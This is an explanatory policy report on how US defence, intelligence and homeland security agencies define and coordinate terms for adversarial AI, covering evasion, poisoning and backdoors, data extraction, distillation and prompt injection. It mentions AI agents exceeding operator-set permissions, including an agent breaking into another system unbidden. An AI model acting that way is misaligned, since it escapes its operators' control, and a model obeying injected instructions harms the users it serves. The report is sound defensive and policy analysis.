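# Agreeing on common terms for adversarial AI across US defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies

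## What adversarial AI is and which US agencies deal with it

Adversarial AI is a loose term for hostile activity involving artificial intelligence (AI). Most often it means an attack on an AI system, such as doctoring a picture so that an image-recognition program misreads it, or slipping false examples into the program's training data. Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of such attacks and of defences against them. Some officials also use "adversarial AI" for the hostile use of AI against other targets, and the term is sometimes applied to AI systems that go wrong with no enemy involved.

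The Department of Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) each handle part of the US response to adversarial AI. Their roles overlap, and no single agency is in charge. Staff from two agencies can work on the same case and mean different things by "attack" or "incident".

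On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In NIST's work on attacks, the change looks like one of wording. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), offers a glossary for "the security of AI systems". The draft of the next edition (Hamin, 2026) keeps the phrase but replaces "AI" with "SI".

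### How a trained model works and how people attack it

A modern AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. To make a model that can tell a truck from a bus, developers collect pictures that people have labelled, rather than writing rules. A training program runs the pictures through the model, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After many rounds of this, the developers usually test the model, then use it on new pictures. Specialists call the period when the parameters are adjusted the training stage, and the model's later use the deployment stage. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, are trained in much the same way, except that their initial training needs no human labels because the model is given part of a text and predicts the rest.

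The parameters capture statistical regularities in the data, which may not match what a person would look at. Attackers exploit this mismatch. Vassilev and colleagues contrast machine learning with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove a system secure under stated conditions. They knew of no such proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so defenders mostly rely on measures that seem to work in practice but that a new attack may undo.

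Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In a well-known case, small changes to images of stop signs made a vision model classify them as speed-limit signs. The attacker doesn't change the model, and a person looking at the image may notice nothing odd.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the model later misbehaves. For example, an attacker adds training pictures that carry a small white square and a false label, and the trained model then gives that label to anything with a white square on it. This kind of poisoning is called a backdoor, and it is hard to spot because the model works normally until the trigger, here the white square, appears. Attackers can do this because developers gather training data from the open internet and build on models from outside suppliers.

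Training data can also leak out of a finished model. An outsider who queries a model that a hospital has trained on patient records may be able to work out whether a particular person's record was among them. A language model can leak data more directly, because the right prompt may make it reproduce passages of its training text.

In a copying attack, the attacker takes the model rather than the data. The attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct its parameters or to train another model to behave like it. The second method is called distillation, and it works without the attacker ever seeing the original's parameters. On 8 September 2026, NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security, warned that AI companies in China were running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones.

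Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model acts against its operator's wishes. For example, a stranger might send an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, and an AI assistant asked only to summarize the email might follow it. The attack works because the model receives the operator's instructions and the outside text in a single stream. It does more damage now that companies let models browse the web and run commands.

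### Three things that share the name

All five of these are attacks on AI systems, which is the first and narrowest meaning of adversarial AI. Vassilev and colleagues keep strictly to this meaning. They exclude ordinary hacking of the computers that run a model, which they assign to traditional cybersecurity, and design flaws that cause errors without an attacker.

A second meaning covers attacks that people carry out with AI. The target may not contain any AI. For example, a criminal might use a language model to write convincing fraudulent emails or search a company's software for vulnerabilities. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in a statement that NSA published that AI "is rapidly transforming cyber risk". Defending against these attacks mostly means protecting networks, and someone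 can be good at it while knowing little about how models learn. The two meanings sometimes overlap, for instance when an attacker uses one model to write prompt injections against another.

AI systems can also misbehave without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) defines one kind of such misbehaviour, a "control incident", as an incident in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. So if an agent makes an unauthorised payment because of hidden text in an invoice, the cause is prompt injection, and the agencies count the payment as instructed. The same payment is a control incident if nobody directed the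 agent to make it. The agencies add that the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without being told to.

Distinguishing attacks from other incidents depends on knowing whether there was an attacker, which investigators may learn late or never. A camera system that misreads a stop sign because of a sticker leaves the same wrong entry in the log as one that misreads it because of snow. This may be one reason why people who deal with incidents tend to prefer a broad term. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, group intentional causes such as data poisoning and unintentional ones such as user error under "AI incident". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*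 (2026) is similarly broad, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Used this way, the term could cover every attack on an AI system, along with many events that are not attacks.

### Who does what

The Department of Defense runs the armed forces and has to secure the AI they use. It is also called the Department of War. NSA used this newer name in a notice of 1 October 2026, but NIST's web page for its AI centre still has the older one.

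NSA is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. It collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security systems, which are government systems for intelligence, military or classified work that have their own security rules. Its AI Security Center, now the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, covers national security systems and the defence industrial base (the companies that supply the military). The centre looks for weaknesses in AI systems, works with industry and publishes advice. It defines AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Poisoning can make a system learn the wrong thing, evasion and prompt injection can make it do the wrong thing, and extraction of training data can make it reveal the wrong thing. The centre also says it exists partly because adversaries use AI to harm the country,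 which is the second meaning of adversarial AI.

The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community, the group of agencies that includes the NSA, the CIA and part of the FBI. The director's office sets priorities and coordinates joint assessments, such as whether a foreign state is behind an attack, but it does not defend other organisations' networks.

The Department of Homeland Security handles the civilian side. Its Science and Technology Directorate does research and testing for the rest of the department. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. Most of that infrastructure is privately owned, and much of CISA's work with the owners depends on their willingness to cooperate. CISA's place in the newest federal work on AI security is uncertain. Geller (2026), in *White House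 AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported in October that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" in that work.

The FBI, part of the Justice Department, investigates computer crime and foreign spying inside the United States. When it investigates an attack on an AI system, it tries to identify the attacker and gather evidence that prosecutors can use in court.

NIST is part of the Commerce Department and has no operational role. It writes standards and guidance, including the taxonomy of attacks, and its AI guidance is voluntary. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre is the government's main contact for companies that want their AI systems tested. It leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, and it examines foreign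 adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other hidden behaviour. It must also coordinate its evaluations with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence community, which requires common terms.

### One attack at a port

A hypothetical case shows how the agencies' duties overlap. A private company operates a terminal at a commercial port, and the armed forces ship equipment through it. Cameras at the gate photograph every container, and an AI tool uses the images to identify each one and flag any signs of tampering. The company uses the tool for its commercial traffic, and a military unit uses it to check its own cargo. Someone then feeds the tool manipulated images, and for two weeks it passes containers it should have flagged.

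This is a fairly simple case of evasion. Many bodies could claim a role, including the Coast Guard, which is also part of Homeland Security and regulates port security.

| Body | What it could point to |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Its unit relied on the tool, and its cargo went through the gate |
| NSA | The military's side of the tool may be a national security system, and the vendor may be a defence supplier |
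| Director of National Intelligence | If a foreign state is a suspect, several intelligence agencies need one assessment |
| CISA | The terminal is critical infrastructure in private hands |
| Coast Guard | It regulates the port's security |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Homeland Security may want to test whether similar tools have the same weakness |
| FBI | Someone may have committed a federal crime or worked for a foreign intelligence service |
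| NIST | Its centre may examine the model, especially if a foreign company built it |

These claims are compatible. Agencies already cooperate on related problems. In December 2025, for example, NSA, CISA and Australia's cyber security centre were among the bodies that issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

People could describe this event in several ways. Until somebody finds the altered images, the company would call it a malfunction. Afterwards, a NIST researcher would call it evasion. Defence and intelligence staff might also class it as "counter-AI", a term that can mean either actions that defeat an AI system or protection against those actions. It is harder to say whether the event is a cybersecurity incident. Under the federal definition that NIST, NSA and CISA cite, an incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority,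 jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system, or that breaks the law or security policy. Suppose the attacker only painted a pattern on some containers, and the cameras, network and software all worked as designed. One analyst could reasonably say that the system's integrity has suffered because it now holds false records. Another could say that there was no intrusion, and send the case to the people who maintain the tool.

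### Definitions, glossaries, taxonomies and crosswalks

Agencies can produce several kinds of document to resolve such a disagreement, and it helps to distinguish them. A definition states what one term covers. For example, the definition "Evasion is altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output" applies to the painted containers whether or not anyone broke into a computer.

A glossary lists terms and their definitions, usually in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up "evasion" and "poisoning" without learning how the two relate.

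A taxonomy shows how terms relate by sorting what they describe into classes, and the classes depend on the criteria used. Sorting attacks by when they happen puts poisoning in the training stage, and evasion and prompt injection in deployment. Sorting them by what the attacker wants can put poisoning with evasion, because both can make a model give wrong answers, and puts the extraction of training data in a different class. Two agencies can therefore agree on every definition in a glossary and still count their attacks under different headings.

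A crosswalk is a table that maps one body's terms onto another's without replacing either. Two rows of one might look like this:

| Term in use elsewhere | Nearest term at NIST | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| "Confidentiality", in traditional cybersecurity | "Privacy compromise" | In part: the NIST term also takes in models whose outputs expose their training data |
| "Backdoors" and "trojans", separate entries for In-Q-Tel | "Backdoor pattern" | Two entries map onto one, since NIST's glossary allows "trojan" as another word for it |

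A crosswalk requires the least change from the agencies, since each keeps its own vocabulary and rules. The last column matters most, because without it a reader will take "nearest term" to mean "same term", and an analyst who adds up two agencies' figures may count one backdoor twice.

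## Deciding whether definitions should come first

Agencies can settle common terms for adversarial AI first and then build joint reporting, research and response on them, or they can start working together and define a term whenever a misunderstanding shows that they need one. Timing matters because agreement can take years, and attacks will continue in the meantime.

### What goes wrong without shared terms

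The plainest argument for settling terms first is that, without shared definitions, agencies can count the same incidents differently. Suppose three agencies receive the same ten reports in one month. Three reports describe manipulated inputs that fooled a model, and two describe poisoned data sets. Another three describe phishing campaigns in which criminals used a language model to write the emails. The last two describe AI agents that exceeded their permissions with no attacker involved. Each agency then publishes a figure for "adversarial AI".

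| What the reports describe | Agency that counts attacks on AI | Agency that adds hostile use of AI | Agency that counts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Poisoned data sets | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI-written phishing campaigns | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Agents that exceeded their permissions | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Each total is correct under that agency's definition. But a congressional aide who compares them might conclude that one agency is missing half the problem, and adding them up would give 23 events when there were only ten. If the phishing campaigns double to six the next month and nothing else changes, one agency will report no increase, another a 38 per cent rise and the third a 30 per cent rise.

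People can also miss research they need because it goes by a different name. Siva Kumar and Anderson note in *AI Security*, an excerpt from their 2023 book, that military circles sometimes call adversarial machine learning "counter AI". A Homeland Security official searching for projects on adversarial machine learning could miss a Defense project on "counter AI" and pay to test the same defence again.

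Warnings are easy to misread in the same way. If an agency tells port operators that adversarial AI activity is rising, an operator may spend a week checking its camera software for manipulated images when the warning was about phishing.

In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, called on all government agencies to "develop and apply an adversarial ML threat framework" (quoted by Siva Kumar and Anderson). The wording could mean one framework for the whole government or one for each agency, which would leave the agencies with more vocabularies to reconcile.

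### How much a common vocabulary is worth

Few people have tried to compare the value of shared terms with that of other security work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is one attempt, and it draws on more than 20 experts to rank projects that could improve AI security. It comes from RAND, a policy research institute, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

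The researchers invited 30 people to hour-long interviews, and five took part. From those conversations they drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts scored the effort that each project would take, and the researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. They combined the results in a formula:

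Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project, which the researchers assume would share the credit equally with the existing ones.

A standard taxonomy ranked ninth on the published list of the ten most cost-effective projects. Its raw score placed it tenth, but the researchers left out a higher-scoring project that was already on their list of the most important projects. The taxonomy did not make that list. Its importance score was 15.20, compared with 35.20 for the tenth most important project and 46.75 for government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies. The experts therefore saw the taxonomy as fairly cost-effective but not as a pressing need.

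The ranking is fragile, though. Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted the five-point scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, which gives a rating of 5 ten times the weight of a 4. Ten raters who gave one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s would produce an average of exactly 15.2. If the rater who gave the 5 had given a 4, the average would fall to 6.2 and the taxonomy would drop out of the cost-effectiveness list. One more 5 in place of a 4 would lift it to sixth by raw score. The project the experts rated also differs a little from a vocabulary for attacks. It was to clarify what "AI security" means and how it relates to trustworthiness, control and alignment (roughly, whether an AI system pursues the goals that people intend).

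Gekker and two other authors work for Irregular, which sells simulated attacks, evaluations and audits, and a fourth co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They disclose that their companies could profit from several of the recommendations, including specifications for simulated attacks, which came second for cost-effectiveness. They do not name the taxonomy among these recommendations, so they have no obvious commercial reason to overrate it. RAND also had people with no financial stake in the paper review it.

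In the section "Clarify language through a standard taxonomy", Gekker and colleagues argue that without common language, funders, researchers and policymakers may work separately and miss chances to cooperate. They note that "AI security" can mean either the effect of advanced AI on national security or the protection of AI systems from cyber attack. They expect even partial agreement to improve coordination at modest cost, but cite no case in which the confusion caused measurable harm.

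Their advice on how to do the work is more cautious than the heading suggests. They want projects to focus on confusion that has serious consequences, to record real disagreements instead of defining them away, and to "avoid premature standardization", which could suppress useful differences of approach. For their most cost-effective project, a public collection of security tools and guidance, they write that a consistent taxonomy would help but simple tags would be enough.

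The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has given common terms more prominence over time. GAO's *Results-Oriented Government* (2005) listed eight practices for agencies that work together. None was specifically about terminology, and the closest was establishing compatible policies and procedures. GAO's *Interagency Collaborative Mechanisms* (2012) listed whether agencies had "agreed on common terminology and definitions" among the questions for them to consider.

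GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) still includes the question about common terms, as one of more than twenty. It appears under bridging organisational cultures, beside questions about trust and compatible procedures. GAO says its practices "are not sequenced in any particular order". It recommends developing common terms once agencies have formed a team, so agreeing on terms is part of the joint work rather than a condition for starting it.

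For the 2023 guide, GAO reviewed academic literature, interviewed nine specialists and six senior officials who had led joint efforts, and analysed 58 of its own earlier reports. This is good evidence that experienced people find shared terms useful. But GAO did not compare similar projects with and without shared terms, so the guide is not evidence of how much they help or when to write them. For its own subject, GAO noted that "collaboration", "coordination" and similar words have no commonly accepted definitions, and went ahead with a broad working definition.

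### Starting work before agreeing on words

The opposing argument is that agencies find out which words they need by working together. Until staff have handled some cases and seen which distinctions change decisions, they have to guess which ones will matter.

Firefighting is a good example. The Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management opened a joint coordination centre in Boise, Idaho, in 1965, according to GAO, but their two departments had no single comprehensive policy on wildland fire until 1995. Over time the firefighting agencies developed a joint handbook that specifies roles, qualifications, equipment and procedures, so that an "incident commander" has the same duties in every agency. After each fire, staff from different agencies review what happened, and the agencies use the findings to change their plans. The Department of Homeland Security later adopted the firefighters'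 command system for all kinds of emergency.

Smaller projects have done the same. After a 2004 law on recreation fees, the Interior and Agriculture departments set up a working group on collecting and spending the fees. According to GAO, the group helped write a handbook with common definitions. The definitions came out of the joint work, and the people who wrote them already had a use for them.

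Agencies that start by defining terms can get stuck at that stage. In June 2010 GAO recommended a common vocabulary for homelessness, partly so that agencies could measure the problem better. The federal council responsible held a meeting with outside organisations, sent a report to Congress, and held three more meetings with the main agencies. In 2012 GAO still described these as "initial steps".

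An early definition can also preserve a mistake, and the risk is high because AI changes quickly. Gekker and colleagues recall that early research on AI security mostly dealt with inputs that fool classifiers and with poisoned data, when models did narrow jobs inside larger systems. A glossary written then could have covered the first five reports in the example above but had no entry for an agent that exceeds its permissions.

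Correcting a definition later makes totals from before and after the change hard to compare. Suppose the agencies agree to count only attacks on AI, and a year later add agents that exceed their permissions. If both years bring the same mix of ten reports, the total could rise from five to seven, a 40 per cent increase caused entirely by the new definition.

Some boundaries may be impossible to settle in advance. In July 2022, researchers at Georgetown and Stanford universities brought together specialists from industry, government and academia to discuss weaknesses in AI systems. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, reported "deep uncertainty" about what counts as a vulnerability. For example, sunglasses make facial recognition harder, but most people wear them because of the sun. The group still recommended that organisations start experimenting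 with existing cybersecurity procedures for AI. It also urged policymakers to "move beyond standards-writing" and provide facilities for testing models.

Agencies have begun joint work on AI without a government-wide vocabulary. Defense and NSA staff formed the Adversarial AI Working Group (A2IWG) in 2019 and 2020, and CISA has published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents.

Firefighting is an imperfect model for this work, because people who investigate a misbehaving AI system may need to agree on more than firefighters do before they can start. Firefighters know there is a fire, but these investigators may not know whether anyone attacked the system. They also come from professions as different as espionage and software maintenance, while most of the staff in Boise had fought fires themselves.

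An Energy Department case provides some evidence for both sides. The department's cleanup office runs 16 sites contaminated by nuclear weapons work, and the sites disagreed about what counted as research and development. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2021) recommended a common definition, a way to track research spending, and a system for collecting data on the results. By February 2024 the office had an online dashboard that satisfied GAO on the tracking and the data. In December 2025 the office still had no adequate definition, because its 2022 memo to site managers had only repeated the wording of a 2020 memo.

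The office built the dashboard without the definition, but GAO still says a more detailed definition would give the office better assurance about the information it collects. If one site enters a robot trial as research and another enters a similar trial as routine cleanup, the dashboard will add up unlike things, as the aide did when adding the three agencies' totals.

Delaying definitions seems to matter more when the joint work does not expose misunderstandings. Someone puzzled by a word on a telephone call can ask what it means, but a wrong entry in a database looks like any other, and people may use the total for years before anyone notices. Agencies can therefore start discussions before they agree on terms, but compiling shared counts before then is riskier.

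### The Cyber Threat Framework

US intelligence agencies have already faced this problem with ordinary cyber attacks. In 2012, no two of the 17 organisations in the intelligence community reported on cyber in the same way, according to Jim Richberg, who coordinated cyber intelligence at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Readers often could not tell whether two agencies meant the same activity, he said in *Creating a Common Language Of Cybersecurity*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. Some agencies divided an attack into four steps and others into as many as 14. Richberg estimated that analysts who met to compare data spent about 90 per cent of their time converting it into a common form.

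ODNI's answer was the Cyber Threat Framework, which maps each agency's own model to a common one. For 17 agencies, this takes 17 mappings, whereas mapping every pair directly would take 136. For the six main bodies that deal with adversarial AI, it would take 6 mappings instead of 15, so a common model would still save work, but less.

ODNI's *A Common Cyber Threat Framework* (2017) describes attacks in four layers of increasing detail. The top layer divides an attack into four stages: preparation, engagement, presence and effect. Below the stages are the attacker's objectives, then the actions that serve them, then indicators, which are evidence that investigators can observe. For example, one objective at the engagement stage is to "deliver malicious capability". An attacker might pursue it by sending a deceptive email, and the malicious attachment would be an indicator. A senior official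 can read just the stages, while a technician works with the indicators. The framework's word list uses ordinary English. Small Wars Journal's *ODNI Common Cyber Threat Framework* calls it "remarkably free of jargon" and links this to a worry that agencies use terminology to advance their own interests.

By March 2017, according to ODNI, Homeland Security, the FBI and ODNI's own Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center were using the framework in their threat reports. New government cyber analysts were learning it, and several universities were teaching it. This shows that agencies adopted the framework, but not how consistently they applied it.

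There is some testimony that the framework helped. In Federal News Network's *CTIIC is challenging the assumption of cyber information sharing* (2020), Erin Joe, who then directed the integration centre, said that agencies had needed several telephone calls some years earlier to understand an incident in the same way. On a call in May 2020, they needed about 15 minutes. She credited the framework. But her centre belonged to ODNI, which owned the framework, and a security company sponsored the interview. The agencies had also been practising these calls for years, which might have shortened them anyway.

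The calls got shorter once people shared a language, which is an argument for defining terms early. The argument against is that the agencies were sharing reports and holding calls long before that, so ODNI could see from existing reports which differences it had to bridge. Joe also told Federal News Network that the agencies' ability to use the framework had evolved, which suggests that people needed practice with the terms even after they were published.

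MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, which offered another common language besides ODNI's framework. ATT&CK seems to have spread further than ODNI's framework among people who defend networks. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, lists ATT&CK but not ODNI's framework among the standards on which it built its own threat intelligence framework. ISAO's *Collaboration and Consensus*, from a US organisation that promotes information sharing, describes ATT&CK as a common language for practitioners.

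ATT&CK may have an advantage because it helps people with their daily work. As ISAO explains, its Navigator tool links each method to a definition and to ways of detecting and countering it. Analysts can also mark up separate copies and then combine them to see where they disagree. ODNI's framework mainly helps people report to one another. The evidence for this comparison is thin, since neither source measures use inside US agencies, and an agency could use both schemes at different levels of detail. Still, the comparison suggests that a vocabulary for adversarial AI will spread faster if it helps its users do their work.

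### Defining only what the joint work needs

A middle course is to pick one joint task and define only the terms it requires. Musser and colleagues did this on a small scale. They explained six terms at the start, distinguishing an AI model from the larger AI system around it, and presented the definitions as aids to their own discussion. This let them write about AI vulnerabilities while experts still disagreed about what counts as one.

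Agencies that wanted a shared log of the ten reports could take a similar approach without agreeing on what "adversarial AI" means. For each report, they would record whether an adversary caused the event and whether an AI system was the target. Both answers are yes for manipulated inputs and poisoned data sets. Phishing campaigns have an adversary, but their targets are people. The two reports about agents involve no adversary. An agency that counts only attacks on AI could select the reports with two yeses and get five. An agency that also counts hostile use could select every report with an adversary and get eight, and the third could count all ten. Each agency would keep its own definition, and the log would show why their totals differ.

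The log also makes mistakes easier to correct. If an agency changes its definition, it can recount the old reports under the new one, and the false 40 per cent rise disappears. If investigators discover that hidden text in an invoice misled one of the agents, they change two answers and the report moves into the count of attacks. The form would need a "not yet known" option for reports still under investigation.

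This approach still requires some definitions. The agencies would have to agree on what "AI system", "adversary" and "target" mean, and on what counts as one report. If one agency logs a phishing campaign as a single event and another logs each of its thousand emails, the combined total will be misleading even if both answer the two questions. The agencies would also argue over "adversary". Most people wouldn't apply the word to someone who wears sunglasses on a sunny day, but they might disagree about a researcher who fools a camera to prove a point.

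A short list is also not enough where a legal duty depends on how a term is defined. If a rule requires a company to report every "AI incident" within days, the company needs to know what the term covers before the rule takes effect, and a working definition that changes every few months would be unfair to it. Agencies would have to settle such terms first, however long that takes.

When agencies work together voluntarily, a modest start helps because it produces results early. Specialists whom GAO interviewed recommended "early wins", which build momentum and good relations within a group. The agencies could run the log for three months and have two of them answer the questions separately for every report. Where the two answers differ, the agencies would know which term to define next.

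## Collecting the definitions in use and finding where they conflict

However many terms agencies plan to define, somebody first has to find out what each body already means by them. The simplest method is to copy the definitions into one table, word for word where possible, and note the date, legal standing and purpose of each. Sensible terms to start with are "adversarial AI", "adversarial machine learning", "counter-AI" and "AI security".

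### What to record

Exact wording matters because a summary can leave out something important. In 2024 the US Congress told NSA, in *Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center*, to write guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence". Congress defined this as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning how to manipulate one, in order to "subvert the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or an "adjacent system". Shortening this to "attacks on AI" leaves out the adjacent system. For example, an attacker might use prompt injection to make an email assistant open a payroll database. The database contains no AI, but it is arguably an adjacent system, so the definition could still cover harm to it.

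The date of a definition matters because agencies revise their wording. The glossary in the 2019 draft of NIST's first taxonomy of attacks covered "the security of ML components of an AI system" (ML is machine learning). In nearly the same sentence, the 2025 edition has "the security of AI systems" (NIST, 2025). The newer wording leaves more room for attacks that work through a whole system, such as prompt injection that makes an AI agent misuse its tools. Quoting the 2019 draft as NIST's current view would make its subject look narrower than it is.

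How freely an agency can change a definition depends partly on the definition's legal standing. Congress's definition is law, but only for the section that sets up NSA's centre. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body that writes security rules for national security systems, publishes the glossary CNSSI 4009. The CNSS (2015) edition "prescribes minimum standards", and the committee wanted Defense, intelligence and civilian agencies to share it. NIST reprints CNSSI 4009 terms online beside its own, but its *Glossary* warns readers not to view the entries as "official" or "preferred" definitions. An official who copies a term from NIST's website should check which document it came from.

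Missing definitions are also worth recording. One copy of CISA's public glossary, *Explore Terms*, goes from "advanced persistent threat" to "adversary", with no entry for adversarial AI or adversarial machine learning. An agency with no existing definition to defend may find it easier to accept a new one.

A document's purpose often explains why its wording looks odd beside the others. On a web page for cybersecurity awareness, the Department of Energy (DOE) warns that adversaries can exploit "fundamental limitations in AI algorithms". That is enough to alert staff but not to help them decide whether to file a report. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) was written for Congress and covers how AI helps both attackers and defenders, so it uses the term "AI-leveraged cyberattacks" for attacks in which AI is the attacker's tool. In one of its examples, from June 2026, attackers had several AI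 agents test malicious code against different security products. In another, from February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices with weak or stolen passwords.

The table below draws on several more sources. Homeland Security's AI strategy, which DHS (2021) filed with NIST, covers the whole department. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has defined adversarial machine learning at least twice, on a page from 2020 and in *Artificial Intelligence*. The A2IWG, a group from Defense and NSA, gives its view in its charter. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022) is a briefing to a Defense Department audience on behalf of the Army Cyber Institute.

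Three of the sources come from outside the agencies. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked how existing arrangements for tracking software flaws would cope with machine learning. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the Defense Department funds. A former leader of the CIA's digital work wrote the second source, an opinion article for The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The third source, listed last in the table, is the ranking of security projects by Gekker and colleagues.

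| Term | Source and date | Meaning, with exact words in quotation marks | Standing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial AI | A2IWG, 2020 | Attempts to deceive and manipulate AI; wider than AML | Working group's charter | Advancing research on defences |
| Adversarial AI | Bastian, 2022 | "approaches to degrade, deny, deceive, and/or manipulate AI systems" | Briefing | Introducing the subject |
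| Adversarial AI | DOE, undated | Attacks that exploit "fundamental limitations in AI algorithms" | Web page | Raising awareness |
| "Adversarial use of AI" | DHS, 2021 | Use of AI "to cause us harm" | Department's strategy | Setting priorities |
| "AI-leveraged cyberattacks" | GAO, 2026 | Cyberattacks whose "reach and impact" AI magnifies | Advice to Congress | Setting out policy options |
| AML | NCCoE, 2020 | What "malicious actors" do "to undermine the capabilities of ML" | Web page | Introducing a project |
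| AML | NCCoE, undated | Extracting information about an ML system, or learning to manipulate its inputs, "to obtain a preferred outcome" | Web page | Introducing a project |
| AML | Spring and colleagues, 2020 | "attacking and defending ML algorithms" | Research paper | Adapting the tracking of flaws |
| Counter-AI | US Congress, 2024 | Techniques to "subvert" an AI system or an adjacent one | Law, for one section | Giving NSA's centre its tasks |
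| Counter-AI | The Cipher Brief, 2025 | Protecting AI systems from manipulation | Opinion article | Calling for more investment |
| AI security | NSA, 2026 | Protecting AI systems from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage" | Web page | Explaining the centre's work |
| AI security | Gekker and colleagues, 2026 | Protecting AI systems, or AI's effect on national security | Research agenda | Ranking projects |

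Only one of the twelve entries is law. Agencies could change most of the others without asking Congress, although a department's strategy takes more effort to revise than a web page.

### One word for two ideas

The definitions of "counter-AI" conflict most directly. Congress uses the term for attacks, which NSA's centre has to help people prevent. The former CIA official uses it for protection against them and wants the country to master it, writing in The Cipher Brief that counter-AI "becomes the shield that protects freedom".

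Bastian uses "counter-AI" for both attacks and defences within one briefing. "Counter-AI Attacks" covers tricks such as deleting characters from a text to confuse a tool that tracks foreign propaganda, and "Counter-AI Defenses" covers ways to stop them. "Counter-AI analysis" means testing how much worse an AI system performs under attack. In one such test, images altered to fool a stand-in model were tried on a different face-recognition model. Across 100,000 pairs of images, the attacks had a substantial effect on the second model too. A budget line labelled "counter-AI" could therefore fund attacks, defences or tests.

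"Adversarial AI" can mean attacks on AI or attacks made with it. DOE, Bastian and the A2IWG use the term for attacks on AI, while Homeland Security officials have tended to use similar phrases for hostile uses of AI. Dimitri Kusnezov, who led the department's Science and Technology Directorate, told an audience in 2023 that "the adversarial side of AI" was "beyond a cyber problem". According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, the worries included deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). One danger was that immigration officers might not know whether the person they were interviewing was real. The department later published a 99-page document on forged media titled *Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security* (Edwards, 2025, *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries*).

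The department's usage isn't uniform, though. The Science and Technology Directorate also published *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Threats*. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* describes this study as an introduction to "adversarial AI concepts" that should help the department reduce "AAI [adversarial AI] threats and vulnerabilities". In this description, "threats" could mean dangers to an AI system or dangers from an enemy's AI.

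Homeland Security also avoids the problem by describing the risks in phrases a port operator can understand without a glossary. The guidelines for critical infrastructure that it wrote with CISA divide them into attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in design and implementation, according to SoS-VO's *DHS Publishes Guidelines and Report to Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

Spring and colleagues found a "terminology collision" over "adversarial machine learning". They use the term for attacking and defending machine-learning algorithms. Other researchers use it for generative adversarial networks, in which developers train two models against each other. One model might produce fake images while the other tries to tell them from real ones. Still others use it for training a model on deliberately difficult examples. Neither of these uses requires an enemy, so an official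 who searches a research database for "adversarial machine learning" may find many papers that have nothing to do with security. The abbreviation "AML" is even more ambiguous because financial investigators already use it for "anti-money laundering".

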